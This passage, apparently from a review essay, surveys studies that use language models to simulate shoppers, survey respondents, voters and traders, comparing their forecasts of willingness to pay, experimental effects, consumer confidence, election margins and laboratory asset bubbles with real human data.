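| Survey and Amazon | Blind | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| Survey and Amazon | Design described | 14.5 | 12.0 |

When the model was trained on survey data alone, describing the experimental design in both training and testing cut the error from 13.4 to 11.3 points, a small gain compared with what the human data had already achieved. The description helped more when the training data also included the Amazon records. Those records make it look as if people buy at any price, and a model that was never told the design could not tell them apart from the experiment. Describing the design only in the final question cut the error from 23.3 to 12.6 points.

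Another way to make clear that only the price differs is to list all the prices in one prompt. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (Huang and Wang, 2026) did this with GPT-5-mini and clothes from the retailer H&M. In one example, the predicted chance that a persona who often buys trousers will buy a pair of jeans falls with each increase across ten prices, from 95% at $11.99 to 64% at $19.99. The chance correctly falls as the price rises, but it is too high to be credible as a forecast for shoppers in general, since most people who see a pair of jeans do not buy it.

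Huang and Wang therefore fitted the weight of each persona to past sales and added a persona that never buys. For 40 products not used in the fitting, the forecasts missed daily sales by 1.44 units on average, no better than a simpler statistical model based on the products' text and pictures. Rescaling the model's probabilities reduced the average error to 1.38 units. Past sales are also a weak test of price response because shops tend to discount clothes that aren't selling, which confounds the effect of price with low demand. Huang and Wang's test of pricing decisions assumed the fitted simulator was correct, so it provides no evidence about real buyers.

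### Conjoint analysis and willingness to pay

Market researchers seldom ask people directly what a feature is worth to them, because people find it hard to put a number on it. Conjoint analysis infers the value from choices. A respondent sees two or three product profiles, each a bundle of features with a price, picks one or none, and repeats this perhaps a dozen times. A statistical model then finds the score for each feature, called a part-worth, that best explains the choices. The value V of a profile is the sum of its part-worths, with the price counting against it. In the common logit model, a buyer who takes one of two profiles takes A with probability

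P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

In March 2023, Brand and colleagues ran a conjoint study in which text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, chose between tubes of toothpaste. Fluoride had a part-worth of 1.647, and each extra dollar subtracted 0.484. If two tubes differ only in that one has fluoride and costs $2 more, the fluoride tube's value is higher by 1.647 − 2 × 0.484 = 0.679, so 66% of those who buy either tube would choose it. The willingness to pay for fluoride is the price increase that cancels its part-worth, 1.647 ÷ 0.484, or $3.40.

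A conjoint question should suffer less from confounding because it states the rival's price, which the supermarket question left unspecified. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) is consistent with this, though it had no human benchmark. When a model chose among diaper brands, Pampers' market share mostly fell as its price rose, but it rose slightly at two of the higher prices. Some confounding may remain, because a model can still take a high price as a sign of quality. Any resulting error in the price effect would distort the estimated willingness to pay for every feature, which is the feature's effect divided by the price effect. If the toothpaste model had been half as sensitive to price, its estimated willingness to pay for fluoride would have been $6.81.

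Brand and colleagues compared the model's estimates with those of real people. For the 2023 pilot, they took the human estimates from a published study whose results matched actual market outcomes. For the main studies, they recruited about 300 Americans for each product and compared their estimates with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024.

| Feature | Model | People's willingness to pay | Model's estimate |
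|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoride in toothpaste | text-davinci-003 | $3.27 | $3.40 |
| Deodorant without aluminum | text-davinci-003 | $1.97 | $0.91 |
| Fluoride, in a study that also varied flavor | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.60 | $8.20 |
| Pancake-flavored toothpaste instead of mint | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about −$7.00 | above zero |
| MacBook Air instead of a Microsoft Surface | GPT-3.5 Turbo | above zero | below zero |
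| One more gigabyte of laptop memory, income under $50,000 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $17.80 | −$4.40 |
| One more gigabyte of laptop memory, income over $150,000 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $19.40 | $99.60 |

The promising result in the first row did not hold up well when the study changed the setup. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate for fluoride was $4.42 with the pilot questions, $4.95 when the customer's income was left out, and $8.20 when the study also varied flavor and used a wider set of comparisons. People's answers hardly changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo generally did better on laptops, with estimates for storage and memory at 64% to 90% of the human ones, but its estimate for a built-in projector was about $1,074, roughly three times what people would pay. GPT-4o's estimate for the projector, about $333, was close to the human one.

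The simulation greatly exaggerated the difference between income groups. Among real people, 49% of the poorest group and 47% of the richest declined to buy a laptop. In the simulation, 95% of the poorest and 34% of the richest declined. A higher price also made the richest simulated buyers more likely to buy, so their willingness to pay had no meaning.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on human answers about ordinary toothpaste corrected the direction of its estimates for new flavors, but the model still underestimated the distaste for pancake flavor, at $2.40. Fine-tuning on laptops brought the estimate for the projector close to the human value, but it made most of the estimates for tablets worse and did not reproduce the differences between groups. In the human answers, women would pay $249 more for a MacBook than for a Surface and men would pay $50 less. The fine-tuned model's estimates were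 $57 for women and $45 for men.

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Brand and colleagues described the models' estimates as realistic and comparable to human ones. In the April 2026 revision, they call the estimates sometimes comparable but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed", and recommend using models only to supplement human studies. *Large Language Models for Market Research* warns that simply replacing people's conjoint answers with a model's can worsen bias, and proposes a statistical correction that needs some answers from people.

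Newer models still overvalued features in a related test. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between hotel rooms as a traveler's assistant, rather than forecast what travelers would choose. Their choices generally implied a higher willingness to pay than that of real guests in an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel. The implied willingness to pay rose when the traveler was described as a business traveler and fell when the traveler was described as a student. Several smaller models preferred higher prices or always chose the first room offered.

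The most favorable recent result comes from *Your Reviews Replicate You*, in which Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) built digital twins of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. Each twin was GPT-5.1 with access to up to 1,000 of that person's posts and comments. They tested the twins on 163 posts in which a user stated a preference between two options, such as two types of screen. The twin had to choose using only what the user had written earlier. They report an accuracy of 87.73%, which corresponds to 143 correct answers, but they also report 149 correct and 14 wrong, which would be 91.4%.

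Both figures are far above the 50% expected from coin flips. The paper does not report the accuracy of always guessing the more popular option, which would be a harder comparison. GPT-5.1 may have read some of the posts in training, since Reddit is public. The test covered only single stated preferences, and no user took the conjoint survey that the twins then completed.

In that survey the twins chose between 16 pairs of monitors that differed in five features. Screen type mattered most, followed by resolution, and the twins preferred 4K to 8K. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of 8K content and the powerful hardware it needs, which the profiles did not mention. Real buyers might well reason the same way, but the result shows that twins bring in facts the survey left out. Price was not among the five features, so the study does not show how the twins would respond to it.

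## Forecasting reactions to policies, messages and elections

Governments and campaigns use messages, rules and subsidies to influence people, and before paying for one they want to know how much difference it will make. Researchers can measure this with a randomized experiment, in which they decide by chance who gets a message, for example. The treatment effect is the average outcome among people who got the message minus the average among people who did not. Social scientists have measured thousands of such effects, so a forecaster can check a model's predicted reactions against real ones.

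### Predicting the results of experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would respond to the material in each experiment, and the forecast was the difference between the simulated groups' responses. Across 476 effects, the forecasts correlated at 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

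The 2026 *Nature* version of *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Ashokkumar and colleagues found GPT-4 about as accurate as the pooled guesses of many people. The correlation between predicted and actual effects stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so recall cannot explain it. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

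These two findings are compatible because correlation does not depend on the scale of the forecasts. Suppose a health department can send one of three reminder letters about vaccination. Each letter costs $2 to send, and the department values each extra vaccination at $50, so each percentage point a letter adds to the vaccination rate is worth 50 cents per letter sent. A model forecasts exactly twice the true effect of each letter.

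| | True effect | Forecast effect | True value per letter | Forecast value per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 1 point | 2 points | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Letter B | 2 points | 4 points | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Letter C | 3 points | 6 points | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The correlation between forecast and truth is 1, and the department correctly picks letter C. But it expects to gain $1 on every letter and instead loses 50 cents. The exaggeration would do no harm if the law required the department to send a letter, but it does when the department is deciding whether to send one at all, or how to divide money between letters and something else.

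Models forecast effects better than they forecast opinions, perhaps partly because an effect is the difference between two levels of opinion, and errors common to both cancel out. Suppose 50% of people support a tax and 53% do after reading an argument for it. A simulation that puts support at 70% before and 74% after overestimates support by at least 20 points but overestimates the argument's effect by only 1 point.

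Homogenization could be one cause of the exaggeration. Suppose an argument raises support by 4 points in every demographic group, and the groups' initial support is spread evenly between 40% and 60%. If each persona gives its group's most common answer, only personas from groups that started between 46% and 50% change their answers. Those groups are a fifth of the population, so the simulated effect is 20 points instead of 4. If every group had started above 50%, the simulated effect would have been zero. Focalism, which Gui and Toubia blamed for some wrong responses to price, could also inflate the effects, since the message is the most prominent thing in the prompt. Both explanations are conjectures about GPT-4's errors in this archive.

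A harder test uses megastudies, single experiments that compare many interventions on the same outcome. Across 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower than for the 70 survey experiments, though comparable to those of pooled experts. The survey experiments cover many subjects, so a model can score well partly by recognizing which topics tend to produce larger effects. A department choosing among similar letters is also comparing interventions on one outcome, so it should expect the lower accuracy.

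Other studies also found that GPT-4-era models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues replicated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and its effect sizes were distorted. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, as when a discount attracts new customers but not regular ones. Deciding whom to target requires predicting interactions. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, which take place in everyday settings, and weaker results on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data.

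Digital twins face a stricter test, because they are supposed to match particular people. Toubia and co-authors (2025) built a public dataset for this purpose, described in *Twin-2K-500*. They surveyed 2,058 Americans for about 2.4 hours each over four waves. The questions included replications of behavioral economics experiments and a pricing survey, so researchers could check a twin's reactions as well as its opinions. The twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* drew on the survey's 500 questions, but their answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of their human counterparts. Poor human data probably did not cause that result, since the participants answered consistently when asked again and largely reproduced known effects. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, September 2026) reported a new study with the same conclusion about individuals.

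### Newer models and direct forecasts

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested six models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra, on economics papers that came out after the models' training data ended. The models read the researchers' registered plans, had no web access, and forecast each effect directly, without personas. In one question, they forecast how a set of offers would change the share of a shop's visitors who buy something.

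Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations to average them across outcomes in dollars, test scores and percentages. For a yes-or-no outcome with an even split, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an error of 0.1 standard deviations is 5 points. The table gives the typical error (RMSE), calculated from Vivalt's mean squared errors, on 862 questions from 21 papers released in May 2026 or later.

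| Forecast | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.173 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.153 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.153 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.146 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.187 |
| Zero every time | 0.200 |

GPT-6 Astra has a skill of 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect forecast, relative to a baseline that predicts the average effect in the other papers. This score understates the model's skill because experiments measure effects imprecisely, and no forecaster can predict that noise. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract the noise, the skill is about 0.33.

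GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no outcome. A government can tolerate that error when judging a job program that might have an effect of 10 points, but for a reminder letter with a true effect of 3 points, the error is nearly as large as the effect.

These forecasts exaggerated the differences between effects only mildly. When GPT-6 Astra forecast one effect to be 0.10 higher than another, the real difference averaged about 0.086. The models also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results. The ranges from five of the six models contained between 75% and 83%, and those from GPT-5.1 contained 65%. Errors were larger where the ranges were wider, so a forecaster can tell in advance which predictions to distrust. Vivalt suggests that researchers run trials where the forecasts are least certain and the answer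 could change a decision.

These results come from a favorable sample. The plans yielded 14,103 forecasting questions, but only 1,459 matched a published result closely enough and passed the other checks. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast, and found that longer plans tended to go with smaller errors. A few papers also account for much of the total error, so the average is a poor guide to how large the error will be in a bad case.

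Language models may be getting worse at simulating people even as they get better at forecasting what people will do. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study built on Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from some 208,000 participants in behavioral experiments. The study found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant weakens its ability to mimic human behavior, and that the loss grows with each model generation. Jang and colleagues saw a similar loss at each stage of post-training in OLMo-2. A company that upgrades its model may therefore see no improvement if it keeps prompting with personas, but may see some if it asks the model directly for a numerical forecast.

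### Simulated responses to policies

Governments rarely run randomized trials before imposing a lockdown or a national tax, so simulations of these policies have to rely on how people behaved under earlier ones.

Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, simulated how residents of the United Arab Emirates changed their movements during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite played ten personas who varied in nationality, occupation and attitude to risk. Given a date and a score for how strict the government's restrictions were, each persona returned the probability that it would go to work, use public transport and so on. For each type of place, Koaik and colleagues then converted the average probability into a percentage change in visits:

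predicted change = α × average probability + β

They chose α and β to fit Google's records of phone locations from April 2020 to March 2021, and tested the result on dates from October 2021 onward. The comparison forecast applied gradient boosting, a standard machine-learning method, to past restrictions. Errors are in percentage points.

| | Simulation's error (RMSE) | Gradient boosting's error (RMSE) |
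|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 7.55 | 70.45 |
| Shops and recreation | 14.42 | 23.17 |
| Parks | 18.91 | 28.05 |
| Homes | 15.41 | 6.13 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 45.67 | 28.31 |
| Transit stations | 52.55 | 38.72 |
| Average | 25.75 | 32.47 |

Koaik and colleagues report that their simulation improved on gradient boosting by 20.7% on average. All of the improvement comes from workplaces, where gradient boosting missed by 70 points, an error so large that it suggests a fault in that forecast. Over the other five categories, the simulation's average error was 29.4 and gradient boosting's was 24.9. The paper also mentions a simpler baseline, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today, but its results table omits it. Daily movement changes slowly, so that baseline would probably have been hard to beat.

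Koaik and colleagues compared their predictions with real behavior, which few policy simulations do, but the test was small, with ten personas on ten dates. It was not strictly out-of-sample, because the prompt gave the date and the model was released years after the pandemic, so its training text describes what people did during it. Most of the accuracy also came from the real data, since the error was 78.32 without α and β.

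*Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026) is a Dutch study of energy-saving renovations in rented homes. It uses survey answers from 1,068 tenants, who rated on a five-point scale how much they cared about benefits such as a warmer home and how much they worried about barriers such as a higher rent. The personas describe which kinds of obstacle and benefit matter to a tenant, on the theory that paperwork, disruption and distrust decide whether people act on a policy they like.

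These personas reduced the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and the tenants' from 1.48 scale points to 1.09, and asking the model to reason about burdens and gains reduced it to 1.03. Llama 3.1 8B did best after fine-tuning on 4,600 real answers, with a gap of 0.87.

All of these figures need a baseline. Among the tenants' answers, 8.3% were 1, about 15.1% were 2, 36.0% were 3, 22.2% were 4 and 18.4% were 5. A forecaster who always answered 3 would miss by 2 points on the 1s and 5s and by 1 point on the 2s and 4s:

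error = 2 × (0.083 + 0.184) + 1 × (0.151 + 0.222) = 0.91

If the test answers had the same mix, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than this fixed guess with every prompt, and the best fine-tuned model beat the guess by only 0.04 points. The fixed guess would be exactly right 36% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. Xia and colleagues assigned personas based partly on each tenant's own pattern of survey answers, which may have helped the models.

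Xia and colleagues compared the simulated attitudes with real ones but did not track whether tenants agreed to a renovation, so the study cannot show how many would accept one or how much a subsidy would change that number.

### Consumer confidence

The strongest of the recent simulations forecasts consumer confidence, an index that many countries publish from monthly surveys of households about their finances and the economy. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes ConsumerSim, a system built to reproduce the American, European and Japanese indexes from July 2014 to September 2026. In the American version, about 1,750 simulated households a month start from the prevailing level of confidence and revise their answers when economic news affects them.

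Lin and colleagues set the model's parameters on data up to 2022, then tested it on January 2023 to September 2026. Its typical error (RMSE) was 1.02 for the European Union and 1.12 for Japan, against 1.18 and 1.28 for the best statistical forecast. In the United States the two were nearly equal, at 3.99 and 4.03, while assuming no change from the previous month gave an error of 4.27.

ConsumerSim did better than a language model asked for the index directly, which had an error of 4.42 for the United States in the same period. Personas usually do worse than direct questions, and ConsumerSim's advantage seems to come from how Lin and colleagues framed the question. The simulated households compare two months, and the system adds the change to a real starting value. When the households instead rated a single month on its own, the error across 41 eventful months rose from 3.84 to 24.51. As in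 the experiments, the model predicted differences much better than levels.

Such a system could be most useful for predicting sudden moves, because a forecast that extends the past misses them. Over the ten largest monthly moves in the American index, ConsumerSim captured 46% of the change, and no other method captured more than 8%. Most of that success came from the start of the pandemic, in March and April 2020, when the index fell by 11.9 and 17.3 points and ConsumerSim missed by 2.9 and 5.1. In the other eight months, the index moved by 8.8 points on average and ConsumerSim missed by 7.4, only a little better than predicting no change. When confidence rose 8.5 points after a tariff truce in June 2025, ConsumerSim missed by 8.4.

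The pandemic is also the best-documented event in the period. Lin and colleagues tested whether the model was recalling past index values and concluded that this does not explain the gains. However, the model could often recognize the month from undated information, so it could have known that a lockdown was coming, which would help it forecast even if it remembered no index values.

A survey that Lin and colleagues ran in the fall of 2026 avoids this problem. They interviewed 1,034 American adults three times between September and November, after the model's training data ended. ConsumerSim used the first interview and the public news released since then to predict how each person's confidence would change. It predicted groups much better than individuals. Over 14 comparisons, such as stockholders against everyone else, the predicted and real changes in the gap between the groups had a correlation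 of 0.93, or 0.77 without the three comparisons between parties. For individuals, with their starting confidence held fixed, the correlation was 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. That was still more than twice the correlation from a regression on the same information.

Consumer confidence is also an attitude, but it has some connection to spending. Lin and colleagues added the simulated index to a standard equation for spending on durable goods, such as cars and appliances. This cut the error of twelve-month forecasts by 6.2%, compared with 5.4% for the official index.

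### The 2026 midterms

Elections have a clear, public result that nobody can know beforehand. Verasight froze its forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 vote, so GPT-6-sol could not have read the results. The table compares these forecasts with polling averages from the same day. The margin is the difference between the Democrat and the Republican. The third row shows the typical error with the average lean removed, calculated by subtracting the square of the lean from the square of the error and taking the square root.

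| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (RMSE) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error without the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls did better in every row, but 14 races are few. Coin flips would call nine or more of them correctly about 21% of the time, and one extra winner is no evidence of a better method. The races are also not independent. If more Democrats turn out than expected, they do so in many states at once, and both forecasts leaned toward the Republicans. The whole election is therefore close to a single observation of a forecast's lean. The result also suits Verasight's business of surveying real people, although the company built the simulation and published its errors.

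The simulated voters were least accurate for young people, independents who lean toward neither party, and people who did not vote in 2024. Personas contain the least useful information about these groups. Someone's 2024 vote is a very good predictor of their 2026 vote, and other details add little to it. If much of the movement toward the Democrats came from people without a firm party, a forecast adjusted to the 2024 result would miss it and lean Republican, as this one did.

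A model can predict most individual votes correctly and still get the election margin wrong. Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 predictions matched about 90% of real votes. If a model gets 10% of votes wrong and every error favors the same candidate, its forecast margin is off by 20 points, because each error takes a vote from one candidate and adds it to the other.

In *Polling Without People*, a team of political scientists (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) made the opposite error in the same election. They forecast the vote for the House of Representatives with personas that had life stories, memories of major events and, for some, exposure to news. Each persona went through a staged process, modeled on how people answer surveys, before saying whether and how it would vote. After they weighted the answers to match the population, the Democratic margin was 18.7 points, when the polling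 average was 8.7.

The added detail moved the forecast in the right direction. Personas with only demographic traits were less Democratic, and the polls suggested that the country was moving toward the Democrats. Personas that had read news also gave the Democrats a larger margin than those that had not, though with substantial uncertainty. But the forecast was 10 points more Democratic than the polls, and Jonaitis and colleagues describe the leftward bias as a persistent problem. Polling error may explain some of the gap. If the House polls leaned Republican by as much as the Senate polls did, the true Democratic margin was about 12.5 points and the simulation was about 6 points too Democratic.

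One simulation was too Republican and the other too Democratic, so a campaign could not correct the next one by subtracting a standard AI bias. The direction of the error depended on how the forecasters built the personas and what they told them.

### Whether policy should rest on simulations

An election forecast can be checked against the result, but a policy's effect is harder to check because it is the difference between the outcome with the policy and the outcome without it, and only one of them happens. Koaik and colleagues simulated April 15, 2020 at three levels of restriction. Under the real rules, 93% of people stayed home in the simulation, which they call a match with history. Under looser rules the figure was 73%, which suggests the strict rules kept an additional 20% of people at home. Nobody can check the 73%. If the true figure was 90%, the effect was 3 points, and if it was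 50%, the effect was 43. Koaik and colleagues say that their scenarios show plausible behavior and do not establish causes.

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) make the technical objection that the usual way of checking predictions fails for alternatives that never happen. This is their main technical objection because, they write, checking forecasts separates a decision tool from a "Magic 8 Ball". They also worry about the uses of accurate simulations, since a good model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government plan deportations as well as design housing support.

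They propose conditions that a simulation should meet before it informs a decision:

- Officials should not treat a simulation of a marginalized group as a neutral technical result. The historical data that would serve as a check are partly a product of past discrimination, so the developers should also test the simulation against what the community itself reports.
- The people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes, and should be able to contest the results.
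- Somebody identifiable should answer for each choice, and whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation.

The last condition would change much of the current practice, since Koaik and colleagues, at the consultancy PwC, tested their own system, as did Verasight. It is harder to tell whether participation reduces error. Taking part does not make a forecast accurate, although people may notice when a simulated version of them behaves oddly. Luo and colleagues also warn that an imperfect simulation can gain authority just by entering the official record, where later models use it as their baseline.

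The objection about alternatives is too strong for policies that a government can test on some people and not others. A randomized trial measures average outcomes with and without the policy, and 37 of the 39 papers in Vivalt's initial sample used one. If a model forecasts hundreds of trials well, that is a reason to trust it on the next program of the same kind. It is a weaker reason to trust it on a nationwide lockdown, which resembles nothing in the sample. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers still have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about real ones.

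Another answer is to use simulations for purposes other than forecasting. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, worked for about 16 months with a university's emergency preparedness team. The team had never routinely used simulations and planned each event from the previous year's plan and its own reports on what had gone wrong. Together they simulated a graduation ceremony with up to 13,000 agents, which moved through the venue and passed on information during various emergencies. The team used the results to train volunteers, revise evacuation procedures and plan infrastructure, without treating any run as a prediction.

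Starting with scenes that the team could check against reality built trust. Early, flawed versions also helped, because they prompted the planners to explain details of roles and relationships that they had never written down. This approach suits emergency preparedness because experiments are impossible, real emergencies are rare, and the planners know the building.

Li, Das and Shirado show that the team found the simulation useful and acted on it. Their study did not set out to answer whether the new procedures would get people out faster. Planning also involves some prediction. A team that moves volunteers to one exit because simulated crowds gathered there is relying on a forecast of where real crowds will go. The planners are protected because they can walk the route, run a drill and overrule the simulation, while a ministry that asks how a whole country will respond to a new tax has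 no equivalent safeguards.

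## Simulated markets and crowds

Most of the forecasts described so far add up answers that simulated people give separately. When agents can see what others have done, each answer also influences the next. Agents that each seem plausible when checked individually can then produce a crowd unlike any that real people would form.

### How a small shared error grows

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, rebuilt a laboratory market from 2009 that shows the mechanism well. Six participants forecast a price for 50 rounds and earn more when their forecasts are accurate. Apart from a little random noise, their own average forecast sets the price:

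price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60 and the forecasts come true. Suppose the price starts at 65 instead. If all six expect it to stay there, the gap above 60 shrinks by about 5% a round, and after 50 rounds the price is 60.4. If they expect the gap to widen by 10% each round, their first forecast is 65.5, the gap grows by about 5% a round, and after 50 rounds the price is 111.

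A check of one agent would hardly flag an error of half a unit on a price of 65. If some agents had been half a unit too high and others half a unit too low, the average would have been right and the price would have drifted back to 60. But agents that run on the same model tend to err in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel out.

Feedback can also be negative. Farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest pushes the price down. In the version of the market with this feedback, a shared forecast that is too high produces a price that is too low, which contradicts the forecast in the next round.

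With human participants, prices settled near 60 within about ten rounds under negative feedback. Under positive feedback they swung widely, and in some groups they never settled. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran GPT-4 in spring 2024, and its prices took 10 to 15 rounds to settle under negative feedback. GPT-3.5 took about 25. Like people, both models followed trends under positive feedback and ignored them under negative feedback. But the simulated forecasters varied less than the human ones, and GPT-4's prices never settled when each agent could reread the reasoning behind only its latest forecast instead of its last three. A forecaster would have needed the human results to know which memory setting to use.

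The one clear price bubble in the GPT-3.5 simulations burst partly by chance. An agent wrote that it expected the price to keep rising, but then gave a forecast 2.5 units lower than its previous one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute this to the randomness setting. Analysts could therefore be misled if they use agents' written reasons to explain why a simulated crowd changed direction.

### Markets with few bubbles

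In a price bubble, an asset trades far above what it is worth, usually before a crash. Economists have produced bubbles in the laboratory since the 1980s, even when every participant knows what the asset pays. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran such a market with people and with language models in *LLM Trading*.

Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% interest per round, and a share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability. After 30 rounds the experimenters buy back every share for 14 units. The share is worth 14 throughout, because 14 units of cash earn 0.70 in interest and a share pays 0.70 on average. In every round the traders submit buy and sell orders, and trades take place at the price that lets the most shares change hands.

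Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with human traders and three markets for each of six models. Each model market had 20 copies of the same model trading. The table shows how far the average price typically was from 14, calculated from their mean squared errors, and how closely the average price path followed the human average.

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | Correlation with the human price path |
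|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | −0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | −0.11 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 0.49 |
| People | 20.7 | – |

Grok-2 came closest to the human pattern, with a modest price rise and a crash. With GPT-3.5, prices rose without crashing. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, they fell below 14 before recovering, which no human market did to the same extent. The model traders also ended with more similar portfolios than people did, which suggests they used fewer strategies.

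Most of the models predicted the next price more accurately than the human traders did. GPT-4o's forecasts were too low by 0.04 units on average, compared with 1.54 for people. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o could forecast human traders, because it was predicting a calm market of its own copies.

Henning and colleagues then put all six models into the same market, with four agents per model. In two of three runs, the price stayed near 14. In the third, a bubble formed, with a lower peak than the bubbles in human markets. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a mixture of fairly restrained traders can still produce a bubble.

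Henning and colleagues warn against using language models to replace people in experiments of this kind, even in pilots. Horton and colleagues had recommended cheap pilots as the main use of simulated people. A pilot with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have led a researcher to expect no bubble in a design that reliably produces one with human participants.

### Newer models and mixed markets

Later studies weaken the case that missing bubbles are a general property of language models. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran 14 models through a 20-round version of the same market. The average price across all models rose above 14 and then fell back, but the models differed widely. DeepSeek V3 priced the share almost exactly at 14, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B were typically off by about 10 units. Llama 3.3 70B, the successor to Llama 3.1 70B, was off by only about 0.2,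 so upgrading a simulation tuned on the older Llama would have removed the bubble.

After a price rise, the agents forecast further rises. Each percentage point of return in the latest round raised the return they expected by about 0.1 points for the current round and 0.6 points over ten rounds. They also traded on their forecasts more consistently than human investors, who often leave their portfolios alone regardless of what they say they expect. Prompts written to suppress or encourage particular biases made the simulated bubbles smaller or larger.

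Ouyang and Sui report a strong tendency to sell winners, the disposition effect that Yee and Koh's models barely showed. This finding is also weaker than it looks, because Ouyang and Sui's measure treats the initial shares as if each trader had bought them for 14. For a trader who holds only those shares, a "gain" means that the price is above what the share is worth, so selling is the right decision.

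*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) returned to forecasting markets with the same price formula, but each forecast looked one round further ahead, and the price could rise until forecasts hit a cap of 1,000. Five of the six human groups in the original 2008 experiment produced a bubble, defined as a price above 300 for at least three rounds when the asset was worth 60. The table compares the human groups with some of the 15 models. The last two columns cover only the runs with a bubble.

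| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average overpricing | Rounds from start to peak | Rounds from peak to half its height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 240% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 325% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 100% | 142% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 212% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 1% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Qwen3-14B behaved most like people, although its bubbles grew faster and deflated more slowly. Saxena and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in ability. In their account, a bubble forms only when forecasters can project an accelerating price but do not calculate what the asset is worth, which is 60 given a dividend of 3 and an interest rate of 5%. Weak models fail to project the price, while the strongest models calculate the value. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when its step-by-step reasoning was turned off.

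If that is right, a model of middling ability is the best stand-in for human traders, and a more capable one would forecast their behavior less accurately. However, Saxena and colleagues picked out Qwen3-14B after comparing 15 models with six human groups, so its resemblance to people may not carry over to another market. The resemblance probably does not come from recalling the 2008 experiment, because Qwen3-14B could not identify it, whereas o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could.

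The same study ran 50 markets that each contained six different models. Only two of the six, Qwen3-14B and a small open model called OLMO-Think, produce bubbles when they trade only with copies of themselves. Yet 52% of the mixed markets had a bubble, sometimes after 25 quiet rounds. All the markets started under identical conditions, so only random variation in the models' answers determined which ones had bubbles.

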